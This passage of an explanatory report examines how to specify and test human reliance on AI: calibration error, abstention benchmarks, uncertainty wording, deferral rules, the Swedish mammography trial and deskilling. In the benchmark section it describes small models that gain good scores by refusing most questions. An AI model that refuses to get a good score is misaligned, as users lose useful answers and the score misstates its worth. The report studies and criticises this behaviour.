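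Meeting the pass mark of 60 in 900, or 6.7%, is meant to show that the true rate is below 10%. With the correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier, the 900 answers carry as much information as about 237 independent ones. A group with a true rate of 10% would pass about 4% of the time, and a group with a true rate of 5% would pass nearly 90% of the time. A single hospital with 20 radiographers would collect the equivalent of only 79 independent answers, so the provider has to combine results from several hospitals.

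A pass would cover only mistakes that the panel could spot, and radiographers may accept more of the subtler ones. A separate requirement should limit underreliance, which hospitals could measure by adding an equal number of old X-rays with correct labels. Together, the two sets would add about 1% to each radiographer's reading.

The results say much less about individuals. A radiographer who reads 1,000 X-rays a month would see five planted errors. A doctor who sends 800 AI-drafted emails a month would see 0.8 on average at the proposed rate of one in a thousand, and would see none at all in 45% of months. The European screeners saw about 58 planted weapons a month. The table shows what a perfect record would prove with 95% confidence, if the person's true rate stayed constant:

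| | Planted errors or weapons in a month | After a perfect month | After a perfect year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.8 | Almost nothing | True miss rate below about 26% |
| Radiographer | 5 | Below about 45% | Below about 5% |
| Airport screener | 58 | Below about 5% | Below about 0.4% |

If a radiographer accepts one of the five planted errors in a month, their true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%. Chance would still affect the results over three months. If all 60 radiographers had a true rate of 10%, about three would accept four or more planted errors. A radiographer with a true rate of 30% would have a 30% chance of accepting fewer than four and so not being flagged.

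Comparing individuals fairly takes even more data. An earlier study of TIP, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommended combining many results and using a large, representative image library. Buser and colleagues calculated how many planted images each screener would need for various levels of reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people instead of chance. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a result has consequences for the person, and reaching that level took 214 images on average. If radiographers differed from one another about as much as those screeners, collecting that many results for each of them would take more than three years of drills.

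## Language models that state their uncertainty

Tests with users are slow. The drill for radiographers needs at least 60 readers and three months to produce a single result. A provider can test a system's output much faster because this needs no participants.

Language models can say in words how sure they are of an answer, or decline to give one. Requirements for either are system-behaviour requirements, so they can be tested on the model's output. Users who know which answers are doubtful could check those and accept the rest, but testing the output can't show whether they do.

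### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. When it gives 300 answers with 80% confidence, about 240 of them should be right. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into groups with similar stated confidence and calculates:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ ÷ *N*) × |*a*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|

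Here *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in group *i*, *N* is the total number of answers, *a*ᵢ is the share of the group's answers that are right, and *c*ᵢ is the group's average stated confidence. The result is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size.

Suppose a hypothetical assistant answers 1,000 questions from hospital staff about drug doses:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
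|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 470 | 94% | 1 point | 0.5 |
| 80% | 300 | 234 | 78% | 2 points | 0.6 |
| 60% | 200 | 126 | 63% | 3 points | 0.6 |

The ECE is 1.7 percentage points. Even a perfectly calibrated assistant would average about 1.5 points on a test of this size, because of chance variation, so the assistant looks almost faultless. But the 500 answers with 95% confidence include two kinds of question:

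| Kind of question | Answers with 95% confidence | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults' doses | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Children's doses | 50 | 29 | 58% |

The assistant is overconfident by 37 points about children's doses. This does not show in the overall figure because questions about children are rare and the assistant is slightly underconfident about adults' doses. A nurse who accepted every answer the assistant gave with 95% confidence would accept 21 wrong doses for children.

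A requirement should therefore limit the calibration error for each important kind of question as well as overall. The tester can check only the kinds that somebody thought to list, and the result is imprecise for any kind with few questions. With 50 questions on children's doses, the assistant's true accuracy on them could be anywhere from about 43% to 72%. Even 72% is far below 95%, so 50 questions are enough to show a serious fault.

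A low ECE can also be useless. The assistant is right on 830 of the 1,000 questions. If it gave every answer with 83% confidence, its ECE would be zero, but the stated confidence would not help nurses find the 170 wrong answers. A more useful requirement might be: "At least 97% of answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more shall be right, and at least 40% of all answers shall have that confidence." An assistant that always stated 83% would fail the second part. The assistant in the example would fail the first part, because only 94% of its answers at that confidence are right.

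Accurate confidence figures could also change how a tester judges the users. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes Fok and Weld's proposal to judge reliance by what the user could expect, not by how the answer turned out. In their example, an unsure person who is right 60% of the time follows an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. This seems appropriate even in the rare case where the AI is wrong.

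A nurse who is right about children's doses 80% of the time would reasonably accept an answer that the AI gives with 95% confidence. If the answer turned out to be wrong, the definition used so far would count the nurse's acceptance as overreliance. Fok and Weld's approach is fairer to the user, but it depends on the user having good information about the AI. In this case, the fault would lie in the confidence figure, which the provider controls.

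### Testing whether a model declines to answer

A model can also abstain, for example by replying that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests this with difficult factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models can't search the web and are told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than answering wrongly. Another language model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

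The "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one:

Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, uses the same formula. The figures for autumn 2026 come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

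| Model | Developer | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Max | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Max | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |

The formula leaves out every question a model got right, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the other 42%, which is less than 5% of all questions.

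Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, which together imply that it was right on about 65% of the questions and wrong on about 17%. It gave more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but nearly four times as many wrong ones. Carbon's behaviour is probably better for drug doses, while someone who wants ideas to check later might prefer Opus.

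A model with a high hallucination rate can still be well calibrated. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states 60% confidence in each answer, and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Its calibration error is zero, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it never abstains.

Whether a model should answer depends on how bad an error would be. If a right answer is worth 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*k*, a model with probability *p* of being right raises its expected score by answering when *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). The net score uses *k* = 1, so the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong dose is 19 times as bad as a right one is good, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 95% sure. An instruction to answer "if confident" does not specify this threshold, so a requirement should state it.

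### Scoring well by refusing

A model that refuses every question has a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. That score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. Such a model would rank much lower now, since Gemini 4 Carbon's net score is 54.

Some small models come close to doing this. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that MiniCPM5-2B, a model from the Chinese group OpenBMB, attempted only 29% of the questions in the test's earlier version. It was right on 8% of all questions, and its hallucination rate was 22%, less than half the later figure for Claude Opus 5.5. But when it did answer, it was wrong about 70% of the time, compared with about 21% for Opus. *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that an even smaller model had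 a net score of −1, the best for its size, because it declined to answer most questions. Models of similar size that guessed scored between −70 and −89.

The small models' caution is better than confidently making up answers, but a hospital can't use an assistant that rarely answers. A requirement on abstention therefore needs two limits, just as a requirement on users needs limits on both overreliance and underreliance. For example, a model might have to answer at least 50% of the questions correctly and give wrong answers to at most 15% of the rest. Gemini 4 Carbon would pass. Gemini 4 Argon would fail because it answered only about 48% correctly, and Claude Opus 5.5 would fail because it guessed too often.

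The requirement must also name the test version. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave that model's hallucination rate as 15% in September. Four weeks later, the rate on version 1.1 of the test was 4%. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, from 51% to 50%. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores.

New models can also behave very differently from old ones. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the rate at maximum effort fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra. If the provider of a medical assistant switches models, the hospital's staff may suddenly see far more or far fewer refusals. The provider should repeat the test after each switch and should test the complete product, since an assistant that can search a drug database may abstain more appropriately than the same model without one.

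### How people read "I'm not sure"

A model can state its confidence in words instead of numbers, and people don't always read the words as intended. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer that followed each of many phrases:

| Phrase before the answer | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
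| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that there were about 25 responses per phrase. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be due to chance, but the difference between doubtful and confident phrases is far too large for that.

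People almost never relied on an answer after even a mild expression of doubt. Someone who is 95% sure could truthfully say "I'm not 100% sure," but only 4% relied on the answer that followed it. The word "maybe" may also have lowered reliance. This matters because "I'm not sure" and "not 100% sure" were among the most common expressions of doubt that chat models produced in the same research.

Suppose the dose assistant puts "I'm not sure, maybe it's" before the 200 answers it gives with 60% confidence. If staff rely on 4% of both the right and the wrong answers, they reject about 71 of the 74 wrong ones but also about 121 of the 126 right ones. With "I'm pretty sure it's", they would reject only about 60 right answers but accept 38 wrong ones. Rejecting a right answer does little harm if staff can quickly look up the dose elsewhere, but if they can't, the cautious wording could do more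 harm than good. The assistant's calibration error is the same with either wording, because the underlying confidence numbers haven't changed.

Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested the wording itself in a 2024 experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, in which 404 people answered medical questions with or without answers from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The impersonal wording may still have an effect, and the true effects of the two wordings could be about the same, even though only the first-person results were significant.

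Passi and colleagues note that the first-person wording reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. It also lowered people's confidence in the system and made them take longer. Passi and colleagues cite a warning from Kim and colleagues that this could be undesirable where people already trust the system too little.

A provider could turn the finding into a requirement: "Every answer with a stated confidence below 70% shall begin with a first-person expression of doubt." A tester could check this by reading the output. But the experiment used one kind of question and a made-up search engine, so only a test with nurses would show whether the wording helps them with drug doses.

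In another experiment in the review, Steyvers and colleagues varied how much doubt a model's explanations expressed and measured people's confidence in the answers. Low-confidence wording reduced that confidence by about 25% compared with plain explanations. Wording that reflected the model's uncertainty brought people's confidence closer to its actual accuracy, which is progress towards appropriate trust. But what people believe may differ from what they do, so whether they then reject more wrong answers has to be measured separately.

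Later evidence also supports showing uncertainty, though not always in the model's own words. In the physician trial described earlier, for example, physicians saw a benchmark figure and a traffic light.

### Remedies that backfire

Providers often have the model explain its answer to help users, but a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, with 308 participants, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

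A provider could therefore increase overreliance by having its system add a polished paragraph to every answer, even if the system made no more errors than before.

Passi and colleagues found that each of the main remedies has a weakness:

| Remedy | Evidence that it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations for and against a claim | People's accuracy rose by about 20% where a one-sided explanation was wrong | People can find explanations convincing even when they contain contradictions and fabrications |
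| Background facts for checking an answer | Agreement with wrong answers was 47%, against 61% without them | People became more confident in their own judgment even when the background facts were wrong |
| Highlighting words to which the model gave a low probability | In research about cars, people's accuracy more than doubled, especially where the model erred | In a programming task, the highlights brought no significant benefit |
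| The model criticises its own output | People found 50% more mistakes in summaries | Seeing more mistakes can make people rate the output as worse and reject too much |

The background facts reduced overreliance by 14 percentage points, but people still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, so the system would fail a requirement that people accept at most 10% of them.

The highlighting results differ partly because a word's low probability can reflect uncertainty about wording rather than facts. In the programming task, programmers finished faster and wrote code that passed more tests when the highlights marked code they would probably need to edit. A requirement to "highlight low-probability words" would have been easy to check, but that kind of highlighting didn't help in this task.

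Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, written for teams that build AI products, warns that many remedies can backfire, that explanations can increase trust even when they are wrong, and that the mere presence of sources can make users trust an answer more. The last warning seems to conflict with the 2025 experiment, in which sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. Both effects are plausible, because a source can help people who open it while reassuring those who don't.

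The framework therefore calls evidence from user research "indispensable", and it recommends usability tests that measure how accurately and quickly people complete a task and how satisfied they are. As with the X-ray tool, the tester should report people's accuracy separately for right and wrong AI answers.

### Emotional reliance

Laboratories also use the word "reliance" in a sense closer to dependence than to reliance as discussed here. In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that it was adding "emotional reliance" to its standard safety tests for future models. The company distinguishes healthy use from signs that someone is becoming exclusively attached to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

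OpenAI gives its model difficult conversations in which a user shows signs of attachment, and an automated grader decides whether the model's replies are acceptable. An updated version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version. Giving acceptable replies is therefore a testable system-behaviour requirement, provided that others accept OpenAI's view of a good reply. The test measures only the model's behaviour, so it doesn't show whether people who receive such replies become less attached.

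To find that out, researchers have to follow people over time. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did this in a separate 2025 study, in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers didn't control how much people used it, so loneliness may have partly caused the heavy use. A requirement about user outcomes could limit how far users' average dependence score after four weeks exceeds that of a comparison group. Testing this would take much longer than running a set of prepared conversations, and a new model might replace the tested one before the study ended.

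A test of emotional reliance also doesn't measure overreliance on wrong answers. A model could respond well to a lonely user and still persuade a nurse to give a child the wrong dose. To measure overreliance, the tester needs trials in which users receive wrong advice.

### What a provider can promise

Output tests alone can establish a useful upper limit on how often users accept wrong answers. If a model answers a share *w* of all questions wrongly and users accept a share *o* of those wrong answers, accepted errors make up *w* × *o* of all questions. This can't be more than *w*, however careless the users are. Gemini 4 Carbon answered less than 5% of the questions in its test wrongly, so even people who believed every answer would have accepted errors on less than 5% of them.

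A provider can lower this ceiling by making the model abstain. The dose assistant gives 170 wrong answers in 1,000. If it declined the 200 questions on which its confidence is 60%, it would give only 96, but it would also withhold 126 right answers. The provider can measure all of this without recruiting nurses, as long as the test questions resemble the ones nurses ask. The provider can't use a general knowledge test, because the assistant may be much better at history than at children's doses.

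But a lower ceiling doesn't guarantee fewer accepted errors. Suppose nurses accepted 40% of the original 170 wrong answers, or 68. After the change, they notice that the assistant rarely gives doubtful answers, so they check less and accept 80% of the 96 remaining wrong answers, or about 77. More patients are now at risk, even though the assistant has improved by every output measure. The example is invented, but drivers and screeners face the same problem when a system rarely fails.

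The provider also can't promise what nurses will do when the assistant abstains. They might ask a pharmacist, guess, or ask another chatbot that never refuses. The hospital can reduce this uncertainty by requiring nurses to take such questions to a pharmacist, but the provider can't enforce that rule.

A realistic promise would therefore cover only the assistant's output: "On 2,000 questions that an independent tester draws from the hospital's own records, including at least 400 about children, the assistant shall answer at least 70% correctly and at most 5% wrongly. At least 97% of its answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more shall be right, overall and on the questions about children. The provider shall repeat the test whenever it changes the model." The assistant in the example would fail this test, and its provider would be responsible for the false confidence about children's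 doses, whether or not a careful nurse might have caught the errors.

If the assistant passed the output test and a nurse then accepted a wrong answer that the assistant had clearly marked as doubtful, the test couldn't show why. The provider and the hospital would have to watch nurses use the assistant to find out.

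## Handing cases to people by rule: the Swedish mammography trial

When an assistant marks an answer as doubtful, the nurse still has to decide whether to rely on it. With deferral, the hospital makes that decision in advance by setting a rule for which cases the system settles itself and which it passes to a person. Nobody can over-rely on the system in the cases it settles alone, because no person looks at them. A large Swedish trial of breast screening used a more cautious rule, under which a person looked at every case but some cases got more human attention than others.

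### Choosing a threshold

The simplest rule is a threshold. Suppose the X-ray tool passes an image to a radiographer whenever its confidence is too low, and the radiographer reads it without seeing the tool's label. As before, the tool alone mislabels 50 of 1,000 images, and radiographers alone misread 140. The other figures are invented:

| The tool defers when its confidence is | Images it keeps | Tool's errors | Radiographers' errors | Total errors |
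|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never defers | 1,000 | 50 (5.0%) | 0 | 50 |
| Below 70% | 920 | 25 (2.7%) | 12 | 37 |
| Below 90% | 800 | 10 (1.3%) | 30 | 40 |
| Below 99% | 600 | 3 (0.5%) | 58 | 61 |
| Always defers | 0 | 0 | 140 | 140 |

The tool's error rate falls as the threshold rises, because it keeps only the easier images. The total falls at first, then rises because radiographers get more images the tool would have labelled correctly. A requirement that limited only the tool's error rate on the images it keeps would favour the 99% threshold, which is worse than not deferring at all.

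Researchers have studied this trade-off since 1970, according to *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020). The traditional approach gives every deferral the same penalty, *c*. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and the tool is right with probability *p*, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, so the tool should answer when *p* > 1 − *c*. Radiographers misread 14% of images. If the penalty for deferring reflects only their errors, *c* is 0.14 and the threshold is 86%. Counting their time as well raises *c* and lowers the threshold. The rule works only if the tool's confidence is well calibrated.

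### Comparing the tool with the person

A fixed threshold takes no account of how good the person is at each kind of case. Under the rule that Mozannar and Sontag recommend, the system defers when the person is at least as likely to be right about this particular case as the system is. Their method for training a model to do this is called learning to defer. It can reverse the decisions of a 70% threshold:

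| Image | Tool's confidence | Radiographers' accuracy on such images | 70% threshold | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's wrist | 80% | 95% | Tool answers | Radiographer reads |
| Very faint crack | 65% | 55% | Radiographer reads | Tool answers |

The rule can also account for the person's time. If the time for one reading counts as 0.2 errors, the rule treats the radiographer's 95% as 75% and leaves the case of the child's wrist to the tool.

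To train such a model, developers need past cases with the right answer and a person's decision on each. "Defer" becomes an extra answer that the model can give, and for each case the training minimises:

−log *p*(right answer) − *m* × log *p*(defer)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to each option, and *m* is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. The model therefore learns to defer on the kinds of cases that people handled well. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best possible solution to this training problem gives the best deferral rule. A model with limited capacity can also specialise in the cases that people find hard. Its results may then be mediocre when it is tested alone on all cases, even if it works well alongside a person. Their chest X-ray experiments used simulated experts, so they are weak evidence about work with real radiologists.

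### What a statistical guarantee covers

Suppose a tester fixes the 70% threshold in advance and tries it on 1,000 new images. The tool keeps 920 and mislabels 25 of them. The tester can be 95% confident that the tool's true error rate on the images it keeps is below about 3.8%.

This 3.8% guarantee applies to the average over future images from the same source, not to children separately. It no longer holds if the mix of patients changes, for instance because the hospital opens a sports clinic.

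A guarantee about the total number of errors also depends on how well people judge the deferred cases. Mozannar and Sontag assume that the cases and the expert's decisions come from a fixed distribution. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) similarly defines the expert as "a fixed predictor". In a hospital, staff and their error rates can change. If new radiographers misread 24 of the 80 deferred images instead of 12, the total rises from 37 to 49, almost as many as without deferral. The guarantee about the tool's own error rate still holds, but patients benefit little from it. Some researchers are working on rules for experts who change over time, as in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026).

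### One reader or two

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Swedish trial, called MASAI, compared this with a procedure in which an AI score determined whether a scan got one reader or two. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to one procedure or the other. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the rule:

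| AI risk score | Human readers | What the AI showed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7, low | One | The score |
| 8–9, intermediate | One | The score and marks on suspicious spots |
| 10, high | Two | The score and marks on suspicious spots |
| Top of the high group, extra high | Two, told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm | The same, with a special flag |

This is a threshold rule, since it doesn't account for how well a particular radiologist reads a particular kind of scan. A radiologist looked at every scan, so the software never cleared a woman on its own.

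Readers could see the AI's score from the start, but its marks stayed hidden until they switched them on. They were instructed to do this only at the end of the reading. They therefore searched the image knowing how suspicious the AI had rated it overall, but not where the AI had found something.

The researchers wanted the score to influence readers, an effect they call a "beneficial bias". Readers should raise fewer false alarms on low-score scans if they know that cancer is rare among them, and miss fewer cancers on high-score scans if they know that it is more common there. In the experiments with doctors described earlier, the same kind of influence caused errors.

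Despite the instruction, readers recalled only 38.9% of the women with extra-high scores for further tests. That could reflect good judgment, underreliance on the score, or both.

### The results

The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years. The new procedure had to be non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a set margin of 20%. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table also includes earlier figures from Hernström and colleagues.

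| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of all known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

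The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is below 1.20, so the procedure passed, but narrowly. The published rates correspond to 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. With 84 in the AI group, the upper end would have been about 1.21.

The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez nevertheless treats the 12% reduction as a clinically relevant improvement. A European expert panel is more careful in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, describing the reduction as non-significant.

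The evidence for better detection is stronger, because the difference between 80.5% and 73.8% was statistically significant. Radiologists also did 44.2% fewer readings, and the number of false alarms barely changed.

Some of the extra detection may not benefit patients. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 would presumably have been found later or never have caused symptoms. Finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms is overdiagnosis, which leads to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues are fairly optimistic because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that hadn't yet spread into surrounding tissue. But Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

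### Passing without measuring reliance

The trial in effect tested a joint-outcome requirement: "Women screened with AI support shall have at most 1.2 times the interval-cancer rate of women whose scans two radiologists read without AI." The limit is a value judgment, because someone has to weigh the additional interval cancers it allows against the time radiologists save. At the standard group's rate, 20% more interval cancers would mean about 35 more per 100,000 women.

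Nobody had to count how often radiologists accepted a wrong score, so a good overall result could include considerable overreliance. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the trial's software on old Norwegian scans that two radiologists had read without AI. Of the 737 cancers the radiologists had found, 32 got a low score. If the Swedish scans were similar, about 11 of the 262 cancers in the standard group would have scored low. Readers in the AI group could have missed every low-scoring cancer, an overreliance rate of 100% on those scans, and still have found far more cancers overall than the standard group.

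To look into this, the researchers are now running the AI on the standard group's scans, says Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto). They can then compare how readers handled low-score scans with and without seeing the score. The standard group resembles the no-advice group in the experiments with doctors, but seeing the score isn't the only difference here, because the standard group's scans also had a second reader.

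For a woman deciding whether to be screened, the joint outcome matters more than any overreliance rate, because she has little reason to care whether the radiologist or the software finds her cancer. A joint-outcome requirement can reasonably replace a limit on overreliance when the outcome covers most of what patients care about, is compared with the care they would otherwise get, and is measured in ordinary work. The Swedish trial largely meets these conditions. An AI tool that advises on job applications would not meet them, because people disagree about what a good outcome is.

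### One version, sixteen readers

Interval cancers are so rare that the researchers needed about 100,000 women. The main result came nearly five years after the first woman joined.

By then the software had changed. The trial used version 1.7 of a product called Transpara, and version 2.1 had been available to clinics since December 2024. Larsen and colleagues compared the two on 117,709 Norwegian scans:

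| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All scans with a score of 10 | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Cancers found by radiologists that scored 10 | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Radiologists' false alarms that scored 10 | 25.2% | 31.4% |

Under the Swedish rule, the update would send 58 more of these 737 cancers to two readers but leave 11 others with only one. This looks like an improvement on balance, but the new version also gives high scores to more of the scans that had misled radiologists, so it might lead to more false alarms. Old scans can't show whether it would, because the radiologists who read them never saw the scores. A programme that updates its software could use such a comparison as a first check and then monitor recalls and interval cancers, instead of repeating a five-year trial.

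The result may also depend on the country. Version 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 7.2% of the Swedish scans and 10.1% of the Norwegian ones, so the same rule would send 40% more scans to two readers in Norway. The women's ages and the X-ray machines differed between the two countries. Programmes in Denmark and Germany have also reported finding more cancers with AI, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, but they didn't assign women at random.

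The trial screened many women, but only sixteen radiologists read the scans, and fourteen of them had more than five years' experience in screening. Less experienced readers might do worse, since they were much easier to mislead in the German mammography experiment.

Reliance may have changed during the trial, even among these sixteen readers. AI-supported reading found 20% more cancers than standard reading among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that readers may have become used to the AI and trusted it more. If so, the trial's result is an average over a period when reliance was changing, and later results could be better or worse.

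### Harm to a smaller group

An average can improve while some patients do worse. This may have happened with invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram. AI-supported reading found 31 and standard reading found 40, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.48 to 1.23. To show reliably that AI-supported reading finds at least 80% as many lobular cancers, a trial would need roughly 830,000 women, even if the two procedures were equally good.

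The reported results for other groups are more reassuring. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see, screening found 71.1% of cancers with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The trial didn't record ethnicity, so it can't show whether some ethnic groups benefited less.

A joint-outcome requirement should therefore specify in advance which groups matter and set a limit for each. Where a group is too small for a trial, a reliance test can help. Testers could collect several hundred scans of lobular cancers that the AI scored misleadingly low and count how many of the cancers radiologists still find. This would take weeks instead of years.

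### Losing the skill to work alone

A good joint outcome can also hide a decline in what people can do without the tool. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a decline at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for finding polyps in the bowel. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

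The 19 doctors, all very experienced, had found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies. Afterwards the figure was 22.4%. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

However, Poland suspended its national screening programme midway through the study, and the centres gave the freed appointments to patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors or different patients could explain part of the fall. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed.

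A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
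|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's odds of finding a polyp changed significantly between the first and last phases. But the result for experienced doctors is compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, so a moderate loss remains possible. The inexperienced doctors were still learning their job, which could have masked a loss.

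Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. People may pay less attention when they are used to having help and recover when it is gone for good. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI didn't decline, though the doctors may have improved with practice during that time. These studies justify checking for a loss of skill but not assuming one.

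Loss of skill can make the result of a joint-outcome test look better than it should. Before the Polish centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI and 22.4% without it. Comparing only the two later figures makes AI look beneficial, although both are lower than the original rate. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy have overstated its benefit for this reason.

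The Swedish trial could have the same weakness, because the same radiologists read scans in both groups. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read. Cancer detection in the standard group was 5.1 per 1,000 among the first 80,000 women and 5.0 in the whole trial, so there is little sign of a problem. A comparison with radiologists who had never used the AI would be more convincing.

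How much a loss of skill matters depends on what people still have to do. It matters less if the tool is always available and its errors are rare, but much more if a deferral rule sends people the hardest cases. In the Swedish procedure, about 92% of scans were checked by only one radiologist.

A hospital that uses the X-ray tool could add a separate requirement: "After a year of use, radiographers' accuracy without the tool shall be at most three percentage points lower than before they started." If they began at 86%, the test would need about 1,650 independent readings before and another 1,650 after to give a group whose accuracy had not fallen an 80% chance of passing. The hospital has to plan for this early, because it can't measure their starting accuracy once everyone uses the tool.

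## A fatal Tesla crash and liability for over-trust

Even if a system meets every requirement written for it, someone may trust it at the wrong moment and hurt another person. A court may then have to decide who pays. One of the best-known verdicts on over-trust in automation involved a car crash whose victims were bystanders.

### The crash

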